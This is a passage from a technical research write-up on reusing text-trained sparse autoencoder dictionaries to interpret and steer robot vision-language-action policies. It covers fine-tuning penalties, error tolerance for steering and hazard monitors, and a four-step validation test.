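The middle term penalises any change that the old dictionary can't express. The last term penalises features that were inactive on this picture in the original model and are active now. The model can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. After this training, it correctly classified a pirate ship that the original model had misclassified as a schooner. The schooner feature was still active, but the pirate ship feature had become stronger.

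| Fine-tuning | FVU of the old SAE | Share of old features kept | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Penalty on the size of $\Delta x$ | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Results from chat models may not apply to other models. In the second row, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP's vision encoder on photographs left the old dictionary worse than always outputting the average activation. But this encoder is not a language model, and Morelli and colleagues looked only at its final output.

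The third row weakens the case for using an SAE at all. Simply penalising large changes kept the dictionary's error slightly lower than SAE-FT did and gave nearly the same accuracy. SAE-FT kept more of the old features, but that is to be expected because its loss directly discourages new ones. Morelli and colleagues themselves call the performance gain marginal.

Applying either penalty to a robot policy requires a reference model that can process the same inputs. PaliGemma could serve as the reference for π0.5, but Gemma 2B couldn't. A strong penalty might also prevent the changes that robot control needs, since Driess and colleagues' robot failed at every task when they froze its backbone. Like VISTA, this approach produces a different model, so it is an option for developers but not for someone auditing a finished policy.

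### How much error can each use tolerate?

*Exploratory reading* is the use least affected by dictionary errors. When a researcher is looking for ideas about what a policy represents, a wrong label wastes only time, as long as a later experiment checks it. An unchanged dictionary is good enough if the researcher looks at which of the robot's own camera images and moments activate a feature, and treats the text label as a hint. Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the policy doesn't represent it, because the dictionary may lack that feature.

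*Steering* requires a few directions that work, not a good reconstruction. If $f'$ is the edited set of feature strengths, one can add only the edit to the real activation:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f'-f)$$

The SAE's error then affects the policy only through any error in the edit itself. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, this change alone turned several near-total failures into mostly successful runs. A dictionary with a high FVU can therefore still be useful for steering. Checking that the chosen direction has the intended effect and few side effects is more important than a low FVU, especially after a repair that moved the decoder.

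*A safety monitor* that must not miss anything tolerates the fewest flaws in the dictionary, and average scores are almost useless for detecting its misses. Reconstruction training favors common content, so leaving a rare hazard out of the dictionary adds little to the SAE's error.

The only direct evidence of how often a monitor misses hazards is a count of its misses on known hazards. If it catches all of $n$ independent test cases, one can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a miss rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 hazards without a miss, and showing one under 0.1% takes about 3,000. The test cases must also resemble what the robot will meet. A classifier on the raw activations should raise the alarm, because this method did better than SAE features in the tests described earlier.

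### A test to run before trusting a dictionary

Four checks, ordered roughly by how much effort they take, cover reconstruction, behaviour, labels and causal effects. Published work supports each check separately, but nobody seems to have run all four on one text-trained dictionary in a robot policy.

| Check | Published basis | Inference for robot policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Error by token type and layer | Venhoff and colleagues on image tokens, Naghashyar and colleagues after retraining | That a text-trained dictionary's errors in a VLA will show where to repair it |
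| 2. Behaviour with the reconstruction in place | Jin and colleagues, with SAEs trained on the policies | That the same test is fair to a dictionary trained on text |
| 3. Labels on target data | Venhoff and colleagues, with text labels and photographs | That text labels can be scored on robot recordings |
| 4. Ablation against random directions | Batra and colleagues in vision-language models, Jin and colleagues in policies | That features found through text labels will have specific effects on movement |

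**1. Measuring the error** means computing FVU and the number of active features separately for instruction words, image tokens and any action tokens, at every layer the dictionary covers. Padding and empty camera slots are best left out, because they made the scores in π0.5 look better than they should have. Running the original language model on ordinary text provides a comparison. There is no published cut-off for a usable dictionary, but the pattern of errors can suggest a remedy. High error even on plain text suggests that changed weights are the cause, and an affine map or continued training might help. If only the image tokens have a high error, a later layer or an added SAE is more promising.

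**2. Running the policy on the reconstruction** gives the hooked success rate, which is the robot's success rate when the SAE's reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. This needs a comparison run in which the same layer is damaged on purpose, for example by removing random active features. If the robot still succeeds with the damaged layer, its success with the reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary works. At a success rate near 90%, 50 attempts with the SAE and 50 without can't reliably reveal a drop of less than about 12 percentage points. With 500 each, the limit is about 4 points. Someone who only wants to steer, and adds the edit to the real activation, can skip this check.

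**3. Testing the old labels.** This check uses about 100 features that are active on the robot's data, because a random sample would include many that never are. The test moments should include weak activity as well as strong. A judge reads each old label and predicts when the feature should be active. Repeating the task with the labels swapped between features shows how lenient the judge is. If 80 of 100 labels pass, the true share among all features active on the robot's data is probably between 72% and 88%. If the labels fail but the first two checks went well, the dictionary needs new labels but no retraining.

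**4. Remove features.** Batra and colleagues remove a direction $v$ of length one from an activation $y$ by computing

$$y \leftarrow y-(y\cdot v)\,v$$

They do this to the output of each layer and of its two main parts, so that the model can't easily restore the direction. They also test the same feature on questions it shouldn't affect, such as whether someone in a picture wears or holds something. For a robot, removing a feature for grasping should disrupt grasps but leave the approach to the object mostly intact.

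The changes made along random directions need to be as large as those made by removing features. In a stream of 2,048 numbers, removing a random direction typically changes an activation by about 2% of its length, while removing a strongly active feature may change it by far more. Almost any real feature would look important beside such a weak control. Jin and colleagues set a better example by making equal-sized changes in π0.5's action expert.
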